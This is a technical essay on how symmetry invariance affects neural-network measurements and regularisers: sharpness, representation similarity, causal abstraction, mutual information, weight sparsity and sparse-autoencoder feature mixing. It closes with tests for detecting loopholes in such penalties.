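The last bound assumes that at least a fraction 1 − δ of new inputs lie within ε of a training input, and ν limits how many can lie near the same training input. It also assumes that the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance, that neither this function nor the network exceeds M in size, and that the network is exactly linear, apart from a constant, around each training input.

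These conditions are hard to meet for images or text, where most new inputs are far from every training example. Miyagawa acknowledges that the covering condition is restrictive for diffuse, high-dimensional data, and that the equation for Flat does not hold under cross-entropy loss.

The numerical checks used two-layer ReLU networks with four inputs and 25 training examples. The first bound held in all 11 stable combinations of learning rate and batch size. Of 32 training runs, 28 fitted the data well enough to test the bound on error, and all 28 satisfied it. Every new input in that test lay within 0.15 of a training input, so the covering condition held by construction.

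The bounds limit how bad a flat solution can be, but they do not imply that the flatter of two networks generalises better. Miyagawa adapts a similar chain that Ma and Ying proved in 2021 for ordinary flatness. The new version shows that the argument still holds when symmetries are removed, but not that it becomes more accurate. The value of Flat also depends on the metric, which the theory does not specify. The first step may help explain the earlier negative results, because it links sharpness to the learning rate whether or not a high learning rate is good for the task.

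### An incomplete group or a weak proxy

The failure of adaptive sharpness on transformers has two possible explanations. The measure may not have been invariant to enough symmetries, or sharpness may predict generalisation poorly even when measured properly.

Adaptive sharpness does change along the orbits of attention layers, and da Silva and colleagues report better correlations after correcting this defect, which supports the first reading. But that reading doesn't explain the ResNet results. The ResNets have no attention layers, and adaptive sharpness is already invariant to the rescaling and reordering of their neurons, yet it still failed to rank models trained with different augmentation.

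The negative correlations are also hard to explain by missing symmetries alone. If a network's position on its orbit were random, it would only add noise, which pulls a correlation towards zero without reversing it. To reverse the correlation, the position would have to depend on training settings that also affect test error. This is possible, because weight decay and the learning rate both influence how balanced the weights become, but the learning rate alone is a simpler explanation for the CLIP results.

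Rényi sharpness also supports this view. It is invariant to fewer rescalings than adaptive sharpness but reportedly predicts generalisation better, so the choice of what to measure can matter more than the size of the symmetry group. Missing symmetries probably explain some of the poor results on transformers, but the second interpretation fits more of the evidence. A better test would compute raw, adaptive and geodesic sharpness on the same models, compare only models trained with the same learning rate, and fix the expected sign of the correlation and all free settings in advance.

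## How invariance costs power to constrain the mechanism

Adaptive sharpness may have failed on transformers partly because it was invariant to too few transformations, but a measure can also be invariant to too many. Each transformation that a designer adds to the group can put more networks on the same orbit, and an invariant penalty gives all of them the same score. If some of those networks work by different mechanisms, the penalty cannot favour one of those mechanisms over another.

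### The limiting case

Suppose a measurement M has the same value for any two parameter settings that compute the same function. Then M depends only on the function, so M(θ) = m(f_θ) for some m, where f_θ is the function that setting θ computes. A KL penalty is one example. Two settings that compute the same function by different mechanisms have the same task loss and the same penalty, so the objective is equal for both, whatever the penalty weight λ.

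For example, a small network can compute the absolute value |x| in two ways:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) or 2·ReLU(x) − x

At x = 3 these give 3 + 0 and 6 − 3, and at x = −3 both give 0 + 3. The first network has one neuron for each side of zero, while the second has a single neuron and a direct connection from input to output. Switching off the neuron ReLU(x) at x = 3 changes the first network's output to 0 and the second's to −3.

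A continuous path of networks connects the two:

(1 + t)·ReLU(x) + (1 − t)·ReLU(−x) − t·x

This equals |x| for every t from 0 to 1, so a penalty that depends only on the function is constant along the whole path. Less invariant penalties vary along it. Once each neuron's weights are balanced, weight decay comes to 2(1 + t) + 2(1 − t) + t² = 4 + t², which favours the first network. A count of nonzero weights favours the second network, which has 3 to the first's 4. Balanced weight decay and the count are both invariant to rescaling neurons, yet each can still distinguish between the mechanisms.

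The mechanism can affect later training, even though the two networks start with identical outputs on every input. Suppose a developer fine-tunes both networks, including the direct connection, on positive inputs only, with a target of 2x. If the steps are infinitely small and the neuron's incoming weight starts at 1, the output at x = −3 falls from 3 to 2.18 in the first network and to 2.55 in the second.

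A penalty on the function can still influence the mechanism indirectly. Penalising errors on inputs outside the training set rules out any mechanism, such as a lookup table, that works only on the training inputs. The penalty's gradient also depends on the current parameters, so it may happen to lead training towards one mechanism more often than another. But the penalty cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that compute the same function.

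### All invertible linear maps

Measurements lose power well before this limit. A designer who compares activations might want a measurement that ignores every invertible linear map, because the next layer's weights can often undo such a map. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith and colleagues) proves that such a measurement is useless when the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

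Let X and Y be rank-n matrices of activations with n rows, one per input, and p columns, where p is at least n. Let s be a similarity measure with s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z) for every invertible matrix A. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

The rows of X are linearly independent, so adding p − n suitable rows turns X into an invertible matrix X̃. Y extends to an invertible matrix Ỹ in the same way. Let A = X̃⁻¹Ỹ. Then X̃A = Ỹ, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y. Therefore s(Y, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z).

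With 1,000 prompts and a layer of width 4,096, almost any set of activations has rank 1,000. Fine-tuning could replace the model's activations with random vectors without changing their measured similarity to the original model's. A penalty on dissimilarity would therefore be constant and have zero gradient.

Adding inputs restores the measurement's power only slowly. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the linear combinations of two sets of activations that correlate most strongly. Its mean squared correlation is invariant to all invertible linear maps. For unrelated random activations of width p, measured on n inputs, this score averages about p/n. At width 4,096 it is 0.82 with 5,000 inputs and still 0.1 with 41,000.

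Kornblith and colleagues also object that training is not invariant to these maps. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching one direction changes what the next layer learns early in training. Networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components, which suggests that scale carries information. Kornblith and colleagues therefore recommend invariance only to rotations and to rescaling all directions by the same factor, as in CKA.

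Adding one more invariance to that list can bring back the whole problem. The singular value decomposition factors any invertible matrix into a rotation, a separate scaling of each axis, and another rotation (allowing reflections). A measurement that is invariant to both rotations and separate scalings is therefore invariant to every invertible linear map. Rotation is a symmetry of the residual stream and separate scaling is a symmetry of hidden neurons, but requiring one measurement to be invariant to both makes it invariant to a much larger group than the symmetry group of either component.

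### Non-linear maps and the choice of algorithm

The same loss of power occurs in a method that researchers use to identify mechanisms. Causal abstraction treats a network as implementing an algorithm if interventions on the network's activations have the same effects as interventions on the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search tests this as follows:

1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source.
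2. Apply an invertible map φ to the activations of both at some layer.
3. Replace some of the base's mapped coordinates with the source's, then undo φ.
4. Run the remaining layers and check whether the output is what the algorithm would give if one of its variables had the source's value.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, and the search trains φ to increase it. A larger class of maps makes the test invariant to more changes in the network's internal encoding.

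*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on φ, any network can pass this test for any algorithm, under five assumptions. The set of possible inputs is countable, no layer gives two inputs the same activations, some activation at each layer can produce each output, the algorithm fits into the network's layers, and the network solves the task. Since every activation identifies its input, φ can act like a lookup table that places each activation wherever the later layers will give the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

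They then trained three kinds of map: the identity, which uses individual neurons; orthogonal matrices; and reversible neural networks. One task, hierarchical equality, was to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The other was to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the recipient's name. For this task, the algorithm's inner variable records the order in which the names appear. They used small three-layer networks with a hidden width of 16 and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

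| Network | Task | Result with orthogonal maps | Result with reversible networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained small network | Equality | Accuracy much lower in the third layer | Near-perfect in every layer |
| Untrained small network | Equality | Low | Over 80% |
| Untrained Pythia models | Names | Low for the 410-million model | Near-perfect at every size |
| Trained Pythia, 410 million | Names | Close to perfect | Near-perfect |

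The equality results in the table are for algorithms that compute one or both equalities as an intermediate step. For an algorithm that only stores the first object, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map, probably because the reversible networks were too small.

The Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the names task, but the reversible maps could still align the trained models with the algorithm, though less accurately than before training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. In these cases, the map must supply much of the computation that the test attributes to the network.

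This matters for any regulariser that fits a map as part of its measurement. A developer who wants a network to use a particular algorithm might penalise 1 minus the interchange accuracy while training φ alongside the network. If φ is flexible, the penalty could reach almost zero on an untrained network. REPINA's small-network maps create a similar risk, although they only have to reconstruct activations.

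Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They regard causal abstraction as a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm, because even a complicated φ gives real control over the network's outputs. They argue that to explain behaviour, a map should also help predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training. For example, an explanation of how a child judges whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation should carry over to arrows the child has not seen in the task.

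One of Sutter and colleagues' tests supports this requirement. The learned map failed when the names in the test sentences did not appear in the training sentences. But the high accuracies in the table also came from held-out data, so a developer who tests φ only on new examples of the same kind could still accept a map that performs the computation the network is supposed to perform.

Restricting φ to linear maps rules out the theorem's lookup tables, but may miss mechanisms that use a non-linear code. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers have found such representations in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues consider non-linear codes a serious possibility, based on evidence from other studies, and see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

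Even linear maps can find mechanisms that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give an example with a language model that chooses a singular or plural verb. Suppose we add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, but has no outgoing weights. We can write an activation as (g, n), where g is the new neuron's value and the verb is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. "The man" might give (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" (1, −0.5). If we replace the first activation's component along (1, 1) with the second's, we get (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. The intervention makes gender appear to control the verb's number, although the model never uses the new neuron.

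They found a more plausible case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, they found a feature that seemed to represent carrying a one. Swapping its value changed the answers as the carrying algorithm predicts. But removing the feature's two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy only to 98.8 per cent, while removing random subspaces left it at 99.1. The small drop is strong evidence that the model does not need this subspace to add, but it is not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. A penalty that rewarded successful swaps could therefore encourage a feature that plays no part in the model's normal computation.

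### Mutual information and the need for noise

Mutual information is by definition invariant to all invertible maps. I(X; T) is the number of bits by which knowing the activations T reduces our uncertainty about the input X. If φ is invertible, T and φ(T) determine each other, so I(X; φ(T)) = I(X; T). Some researchers have proposed penalising this quantity to make a network discard input details that are irrelevant to the task.

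In an ordinary network, the penalty usually has no effect on the weights. *Estimating Differential Entropy under Gaussian Convolutions* (2018) notes that networks with strictly increasing activation functions almost always give different inputs different activations. Mutual information treats these activations as fully distinguishable even if they are only a millionth apart, so it is constant if the inputs are discrete and infinite if they are continuous. With 1,000 equally likely prompts, it is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, at every layer and for almost every setting of the weights.

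Adding noise makes small differences hard to distinguish, and so gives the measurement a ruler. If the signal in one activation is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the mutual information is

½·log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

With σ = 1, this is 0.5 bits for s = 1 but only 0.007 bits for s = 0.1. Because σ is fixed, the measurement now depends on scale.

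This creates a loophole if a developer adds noise only when computing the penalty. The network can then divide the activation by 10 and multiply the next layer's weights by 10, which leaves its outputs the same but reduces the penalty from 0.5 to 0.007 bits. The orbit infimum is zero, as it was for the L1 penalty on a sparse autoencoder. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several studies that add noise in this way. Sorting activations into fixed-width bins has the same weakness. Neither method is a problem for a developer who only wants to describe a finished network.

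If the noise is part of the forward pass, the next layer receives it too, so multiplying that layer's weights by 10 amplifies the noise as much as the signal. Suppose the next layer has to recover an input of variance 1 that was scaled by s before noise of standard deviation σ was added. Its lowest possible mean squared error is 1/(1 + s²/σ²). With σ = 1, this error rises from 0.5 to 0.99 when s falls from 1 to 0.1.

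The penalty now has to compete with the task. Minimising this error plus λ times the mutual information gives, for λ below about 1.39,

s²/σ² = (2·ln 2)/λ − 1

With λ = 0.1, the signal's standard deviation is 3.6 times that of the noise, the activation carries 1.9 bits, and the error is 0.07. Doubling σ doubles the best s but changes neither the bits nor the error. If the noise were only in the measurement, the error would be zero and the penalty could approach zero at any λ.

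*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) also distinguishes noise in the network from noise in the measurement. Noise in the network need not harm performance much. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) added Gaussian noise to the hidden layers of four-layer networks that classify handwritten digits, and accuracy barely changed when the noise's standard deviation was below 0.1.

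If the noise multiplies the activation instead, shrinking the activation shrinks the noise by the same factor, so rescaling changes neither the function nor the mutual information. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, is one example. If the noise acts on each neuron separately, the mutual information is invariant to rescaling neurons but not to rotating them, which matches the symmetries of a hidden ReLU layer.

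### Penalties that depend on a basis on purpose

A designer can also deliberately make a penalty depend on the coordinates. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced almost all the weights in their language models to be zero so that a person could trace a computation from neuron to neuron.

Counting nonzero weights is not invariant to rotation. A 2 × 2 matrix whose only nonzero entry is 1 has four entries of ½ after a 45-degree rotation of its inputs and outputs. Similarly, rotating the residual stream of a sparse model would fill in most of its zeros without changing its outputs. The rotated model would be harder to read, so a measure of readability should change with the rotation, even though this dependence would be a defect for many other purposes.

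Gao and colleagues used a hard limit instead of a penalty. After each optimiser step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights, including biases and embeddings, was nonzero. They also limited activations so that about 1 in 4 was nonzero.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected neurons and channels, that could perform it when everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average activation. At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with similar pretraining loss. Performance dropped severely when they removed only the circuit.

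The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes one list bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. This suggested that long lists would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, which is what happened. The prediction also held for ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence that the explanation is correct than circuit size is, because size depends on the chosen coordinates. An ordinary model might have a small circuit in a rotated basis that this method would miss.

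The three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand looked simple, but some were still hard to isolate. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while the six channels of the bracket circuit have 283. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

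Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size also reduced ability. Moving along an orbit does not reduce performance, so the extra computation and lost ability suggest that the sparsity constraint changes more than the choice of coordinates.

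Keeping the largest weights also makes the method depend on scale, and readability does not require that dependence. Suppose we divide an attention value channel's incoming weights by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100. The function and the number of nonzero weights stay the same, but the next training step may delete the small incoming weights. A designer could avoid this by balancing each channel's incoming and outgoing weights before choosing which to keep.

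### Choosing the group

A measurement should be invariant to exactly those changes that count as leaving the mechanism the same. A designer cannot work out which changes these are from the mathematics of symmetry, because the answer depends on what the designer wants to predict or control.

One way to decide which transformations belong in the group is to choose tests that go beyond the network's ordinary outputs. If the test is to switch off a hidden neuron, two rescaled versions of a ReLU network respond identically, so rescaling belongs in the group. The two networks for |x| respond differently, so the path between them does not. If the test is to fine-tune for a fixed number of steps, even rescaling can change the result, as it did in the two-weight example. A regulariser meant to control how a network responds to fine-tuning should therefore not be invariant to rescaling.

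| What the designer wants to control | Changes to ignore | Changes that should affect the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on chosen inputs | Every change that preserves the function | Changes in those outputs |
| The role of each hidden ReLU neuron | Reordering and rescaling neurons | Moving work from a neuron to a direct connection |
| The geometry of the residual stream | One rotation and one scale shared by all layers | Stretching some directions more than others |
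| How easily a person can read the weights | Reordering neurons | Rotation |

The right invariance group can be smaller than the full orthogonal group. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) points out that shuffling an image's pixels is an orthogonal transformation, so it does not change CKA, even though it destroys the image's spatial structure. The paper instead connects two networks with a layer that mixes the channels at each position but cannot move information between positions. This layer can undo a remixing of channels but not a shuffle of pixels, so the comparison is invariant only to the remixing.

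## Freedoms that known symmetries do not cover, and how to look for them

A measurement freedom is any change that alters a measurement without changing the property it stands for. Making a measurement M invariant to known symmetries removes only some of these freedoms, even with a well-chosen group. Training cannot lower M by moving along an orbit of the group, but it may be able to move to another orbit where M is lower and the property is no better.

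Wang and Wang counted about 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. A penalty is a single number, so keeping it constant normally removes only one of the 110 million dimensions. The parameter settings that share a penalty value therefore form a far larger set than any orbit. The settings that behave alike on the inputs a developer cares about may also extend well beyond one orbit, and an invariant penalty can still vary among them.

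### A path outside rescaling and permutation

For every number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Substituting x + t for z and subtracting t gives

ReLU(x + t) − ReLU(−x − t) − t = x

for every t. The left side is a network with two hidden neurons and an output bias of −t. Changing t changes three biases but never the function. Both neurons bend at x = −t, and neither rescaling nor reordering can move a bend, so each value of t lies on a different orbit.

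Moving along this path can lower even a penalty corrected for rescaling, without making the network sparser. Suppose the penalty adds up each neuron's activation times the size of its outgoing weight, the correction that Anthropic's team used for sparse autoencoders. It is invariant to rescaling and reordering, and in this network it equals |x + t|. If the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 7, its average falls by more than a third, from 3.125 at t = 0 to 2 at t = −3. At both values of t, one neuron is active on each input, except at the bend.

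No network that outputs x through this layer can have a lower penalty. If the output bias is c, the neurons together have to supply x − c, so the penalty is at least |x − c|, and the average of this is lowest at c = 3. The penalty now measures how well the output bias matches a typical output. A designer who knows about this problem can prevent it by freezing the output bias.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

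*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) calls any symmetry beyond rescaling and permutation a hidden symmetry. It describes four ways one can arise, and calls the list partial. In these examples, h₁ and h₂ are ReLU activations in one layer, so they are never negative.

- A neuron in the next layer may never activate. ReLU(−h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5) is always zero, so small changes to its incoming weights have no effect, and its outgoing weights can take any value.
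- Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active together. Suppose h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and the next neuron is ReLU(w·h₁ + h₂ − 1), with w zero or negative. This neuron activates only when x is below −1, where h₁ is zero, so the size of w makes no difference.
- A later ReLU may erase a bend that an earlier one made. ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − 2) equals ReLU(x − 1), and so does ReLU(ReLU(x + 1.5) − 2.5).
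- The activations may always lie in a smaller subspace. If h₂ is always twice h₁, a neuron in the next layer receives 5h₁ whether its weights are (3, 1) or (1, 2).

A penalty that is invariant to rescaling can still change under a hidden symmetry. The path norm is invariant to rescaling, but it includes every path through the weight w in the second example. Changing w from −5 to 0 therefore lowers the path norm without changing any neuron's activation on any input.

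Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common such cases are using the functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the function. In a network with D parameters and H hidden neurons, rescaling limits this number to D − H, and a lower value points to a hidden symmetry. Their estimates for randomly initialised networks suggest that the chance of having no hidden symmetry falls towards zero as depth increases, and rises towards one as the width and the input dimension grow together. They also proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, networks without hidden symmetries occupy a positive volume of parameter space.

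These results cover fully connected ReLU networks, and the estimates are for untrained networks. Most current language models use activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which are not exactly zero over any range of inputs, so these models have only an approximate counterpart to a permanently inactive neuron.

### Symmetries that hold on only one batch

Training evaluates a network's outputs only on the training data. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) study data-dependent symmetries, which preserve the outputs on a given batch and can differ in form between batches. They also note that nobody knows whether the published lists of ordinary symmetries are complete.

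They give an explicit construction for a layer with H hidden units and a batch of k inputs, where k is less than H:

1. Choose k units whose activations on the k inputs form an invertible k × k matrix.
2. Change the incoming weights of one other unit by any amount.
3. Calculate how much this changes the layer's output on each of the k inputs.
4. Adjust the outgoing weights of the k chosen units to cancel the change. Each output coordinate gives k equations in k unknowns, so exactly one adjustment works.

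The smallest case has two sigmoid units and one input. Let the output be u₁σ(v₁x) + u₂σ(v₂x), with u₁ = u₂ = 1 and v₁ = v₂ = 0, so that each unit contributes ½ and the output is 1 for every x. Raising v₂ to 1.10 increases the second unit's contribution at x = 1 to 0.75, and lowering u₁ to ½ reduces the first unit's to 0.25, so the output there is still 1. But at x = −1 the new network outputs only 0.5. A function-space penalty that compares outputs only at x = 1 is zero for both networks.

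With H hidden units and k protected tokens, repeating these steps for the other units leaves a fraction (H − k)/H of the layer's dimensions free. This is 90 per cent for 10,000 units and 1,000 tokens, but with 10,000 tokens or more the construction no longer applies. Zhao and colleagues show that it also works for the gated feed-forward layers in current language models. A penalty on stored outputs for a few short texts can therefore leave most of a layer unconstrained. Drawing new texts at every step is a simple remedy, because a weight change whose effects cancel on one batch will usually alter the outputs on the next.

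Zhao and colleagues consider transformations that preserve the outputs on the batch, can be smoothly deformed from the identity, and affect only a bounded region of parameter space. They prove that any such transformation is a sequence of steps that each change at most k + 1 units. A search for data-dependent symmetries can therefore work on small parts of a layer.

### Learning symmetries automatically

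Zhao and colleagues also train a neural network to find symmetries without giving it a formula. The network receives the current parameters and a matrix that represents a group element, and proposes new parameters. Its training loss has three main requirements:

- Moving in the proposed direction should not change the outputs on the batch, to first order.
- Applying two transformations in turn should give the same result as applying their product.
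- The average movement should be close to a chosen size. Without this requirement, the network could satisfy the other two by doing nothing.

They tested the learned transformations on the protected inputs, then tested the same changed weights on new inputs. The errors below are percentages of a typical output size. Each is the median, over five training runs, of the 95th-percentile error within a run.

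| Network | Error on protected inputs | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, one protected input | 0.0045% | 11% |
| Sigmoid, two protected inputs | 0.011% | 1.1% |
| Tanh, 24 protected inputs | 0.081% | 0.36% |
| GELU, 24 protected inputs | 0.092% | 0.55% |

In the tanh and GELU networks, the transformations changed the first and last of three weight matrices and left the middle one fixed. Some freedom had to exist, because 24 inputs with two outputs each impose only 48 conditions on 96 adjustable weights. Finding it accurately was harder, and only two of the five runs for each activation function met all the accuracy limits that Zhao and colleagues had set before the final tests.

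The protected tokens were the first 8 of a text for Pythia-160M and the first 16 for Pythia-1B, both pretrained language models. Each edit changed one hidden unit's incoming weights and bias, and the outgoing weights of 8 or 16 compensating units. The table gives the median change in the edited weights and the relative change in the logits on the protected tokens. Each logit figure is the median of three runs' 95th percentiles.

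| Model | Edit | Change in edited weights | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Learned | 0.154% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pythia-160M | Learned, without compensation | 0.023% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pythia-160M | Random | 0.152% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pythia-1B | Learned | 0.069% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pythia-1B | Learned, without compensation | 0.011% | 74 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pythia-1B | Random | 0.069% | 193 × 10⁻⁶ |

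The learned edit disturbed the logits about 129 times less than a random edit of similar size in the larger model, but only 3.5 times less in the smaller one. On three other articles, the larger model's logits changed by 22 × 10⁻⁶, about 15 times as much as on the protected tokens but still very little. These edits were tiny, so they show that the freedom exists in pretrained models but not that it can change their behaviour much. The explicit construction has no such limit on size.

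The learned edits to Pythia were also slightly less accurate than the explicit construction, which changed the logits by 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The Pythia experiments therefore confirm that the method can rediscover a freedom that already has a formula, but they are weaker evidence that it would find an unknown one in a large model.

A separate solver searched small networks for ordinary symmetries without being given their number. In three ReLU networks with 3, 6 and 8 hidden neurons, it found exactly one dimension of symmetry per hidden neuron, all of them rescalings. This is consistent with Grigsby and colleagues, because the solver looked for one linear rule (plus a constant) that works at hundreds of random parameter settings. A hidden symmetry exists only at particular settings, such as those where a neuron never activates.

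### Feature mixing in sparse autoencoders

A measurement can also improve through changes that preserve neither the function nor the property. For example, a sparse autoencoder can meet a low target for L0, the count of active features, by blending features.

Suppose a language model represents two concepts as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the first concept is present in 80 per cent of the cases where the second is. If only one feature may be active, a feature that represents the second concept alone misses the first whenever both are present, so its average squared error over these cases is 0.8. A feature that adds 0.8 of the first direction to the second has an error of 0.04 when both concepts are present and 0.64 otherwise, which averages 0.16. The blended feature reconstructs much better with the same number of active features, but it mixes the two concepts.

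In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found this effect in trained autoencoders. They made artificial activations from five known, perpendicular features, each active 40 per cent of the time, so that two were active on average. One feature tended to appear with each of the other four. An autoencoder allowed an average of two active features learned all five correctly. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and its features for the other four each absorbed part of the shared one. When the correlations were negative, they absorbed a negative part of it instead.

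One experiment used data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, and compared two autoencoders limited to five active features. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88. A developer who compared the two by sparsity and reconstruction error would therefore reject the correct one. With a limit of five, mixing affected every feature. A limit of 18 also caused mixing, but many features stayed correct.

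Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used sparse autoencoders have too low an L0. Their evidence from real language models is less direct than their evidence from artificial data, because nobody knows the true features of a real model. The artificial data also rest on the assumption that the true features are perpendicular directions that add together.

### Features hidden at small activations

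An older attempt to make networks easier to read ran into a related problem. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of a transformer's feed-forward layers so that each neuron would respond to one recognisable concept. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each entry of a vector by its softmax probability:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

This preserves a feature that occupies a single neuron and suppresses one spread over several. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (2, 2, −2, −2), which has the same length, becomes about (0.98, 0.98, −0.02, −0.02).

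On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, but an extra LayerNorm after it removed this disadvantage. LayerNorm brings every vector to a standard size, so both example vectors end up with a length of 2. Elhage and colleagues came to believe that performance recovered partly because the model could keep spread-out features at small activations, which LayerNorm would then enlarge.

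LayerNorm also cancels the softmax denominator, which divides every entry by the same number. The denominator therefore changes the activations a researcher measures before LayerNorm, but doesn't affect what the model does afterwards.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret rose from about 35 to 60 per cent. In a 64-layer model, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. The evaluators saw the texts on which each neuron was most active, so they could not notice features hidden at small activations. Strong activations that fit one concept are little evidence of what the weaker ones represent. Elhage and colleagues later noted that they had become more pessimistic about this measure of interpretability, particularly when researchers try to optimise it.

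### Moving and searching along orbits

The easiest way to test a penalty is to apply random symmetries to a trained model, as Terin did with rescalings, and see whether the penalty changes. The test should use the same code as training and scale factors spanning several orders of magnitude, to expose any small constants or fixed bandwidths that break the invariance. But it covers only the transformations the designer has thought of. For example, the repaired L1 penalty in the two-neuron example would pass for every rescaling and reordering.

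A developer can find out how far the penalty can fall along an orbit by keeping the weights fixed and running gradient descent on the transformation. For rescaling, the descent adjusts the logarithms of the neurons' scale factors. Researchers call a jump to a chosen point on the same orbit "teleportation". Earlier methods jumped to where the gradient was largest, to speed up training. In *Sharpness-Aware Teleportation on Riemannian Manifolds*, Truong, Pham and colleagues (2023) instead look for the point where the gradient is smallest, as a sign of low sharpness, and then take a step to another orbit.

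In the two-weight example with an error of 1, the gradient has length 6.1 at (6, 1). Teleporting to the balanced point lowers it to 3.5, while teleporting to (600, 0.01) raises it to 600, and the loss is the same at all three points. Truong and colleagues define sharpness by finding the largest nearby rise in loss at each point on the orbit, then taking the infimum of these values. They prove that this measure is invariant, as is any infimum over an orbit.

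For a regulariser, the developer can compare the orbit infimum before and after training. If the penalty fell much more than the infimum did, as happened with weight decay in the earlier run from (6, 1), most of the apparent improvement came from moving along the orbit. The search for the infimum may stop at a local minimum and so underestimate how far the penalty can fall along the orbit, and it covers only transformations in the chosen group.

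### Lowering the penalty while holding the outputs fixed

A more general test needs no list of symmetries:

1. Freeze a copy of the trained network as a reference.
2. Train a second copy to lower M, with a strong penalty on any difference between its outputs and the reference's, and no task loss.
3. Measure the remaining difference in outputs on inputs that this training did not use.
4. Check the property of interest by a method that does not use M.

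If M falls sharply while the outputs and the property stay the same, the developer has found a measurement freedom, even if no one has described it before. Davari and colleagues similarly changed an image classifier's CKA values while keeping its outputs close to the original's. In the two-neuron example, the test could move t from 0 towards −3.

The test can give misleading results, depending on the inputs used. If there are fewer protected tokens than hidden units, the copy can make compensating changes that keep the outputs on those tokens fixed while changing the outputs on others. The developer should therefore draw new inputs at every step, although rare triggers may still never appear in the sample.

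A fall in M can also be a genuine improvement if the copy has moved to a better mechanism for the same function. Without the check in step 4, the developer can't tell this case from a loophole.

For a small network, a faster local version is to find the directions in which the outputs do not change to first order, and calculate how much of M's gradient lies in them. At (6, 1), the gradient of a² + b² has length 12.2, and its component along the orbit has length 11.5. Most of the penalty's initial effect on the weights therefore does not change the function. This calculation also detects hidden symmetries, but only at the current weights.

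The developer can also run the test in reverse to look for failures of separation, holding M fixed while training the network to make the property worse. If this succeeds, the penalty would not prevent the same change in an ordinary training run. Neither version of the test can prove a penalty sound, because a failed search may only mean that the optimiser got stuck.

### A second measure kept out of training

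Checking the property requires a measure independent of the penalty, such as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's score for sparse autoencoders. They take the inner product of each activation vector with every feature direction, sort the results across a batch in descending order, and read off the value at position n times the batch size, where n is larger than the plausible number of active features. If each direction represents one concept, most directions should be nearly perpendicular to any input, so this value should be small. Directions that blend concepts have larger inner products with many inputs, which raises the value.

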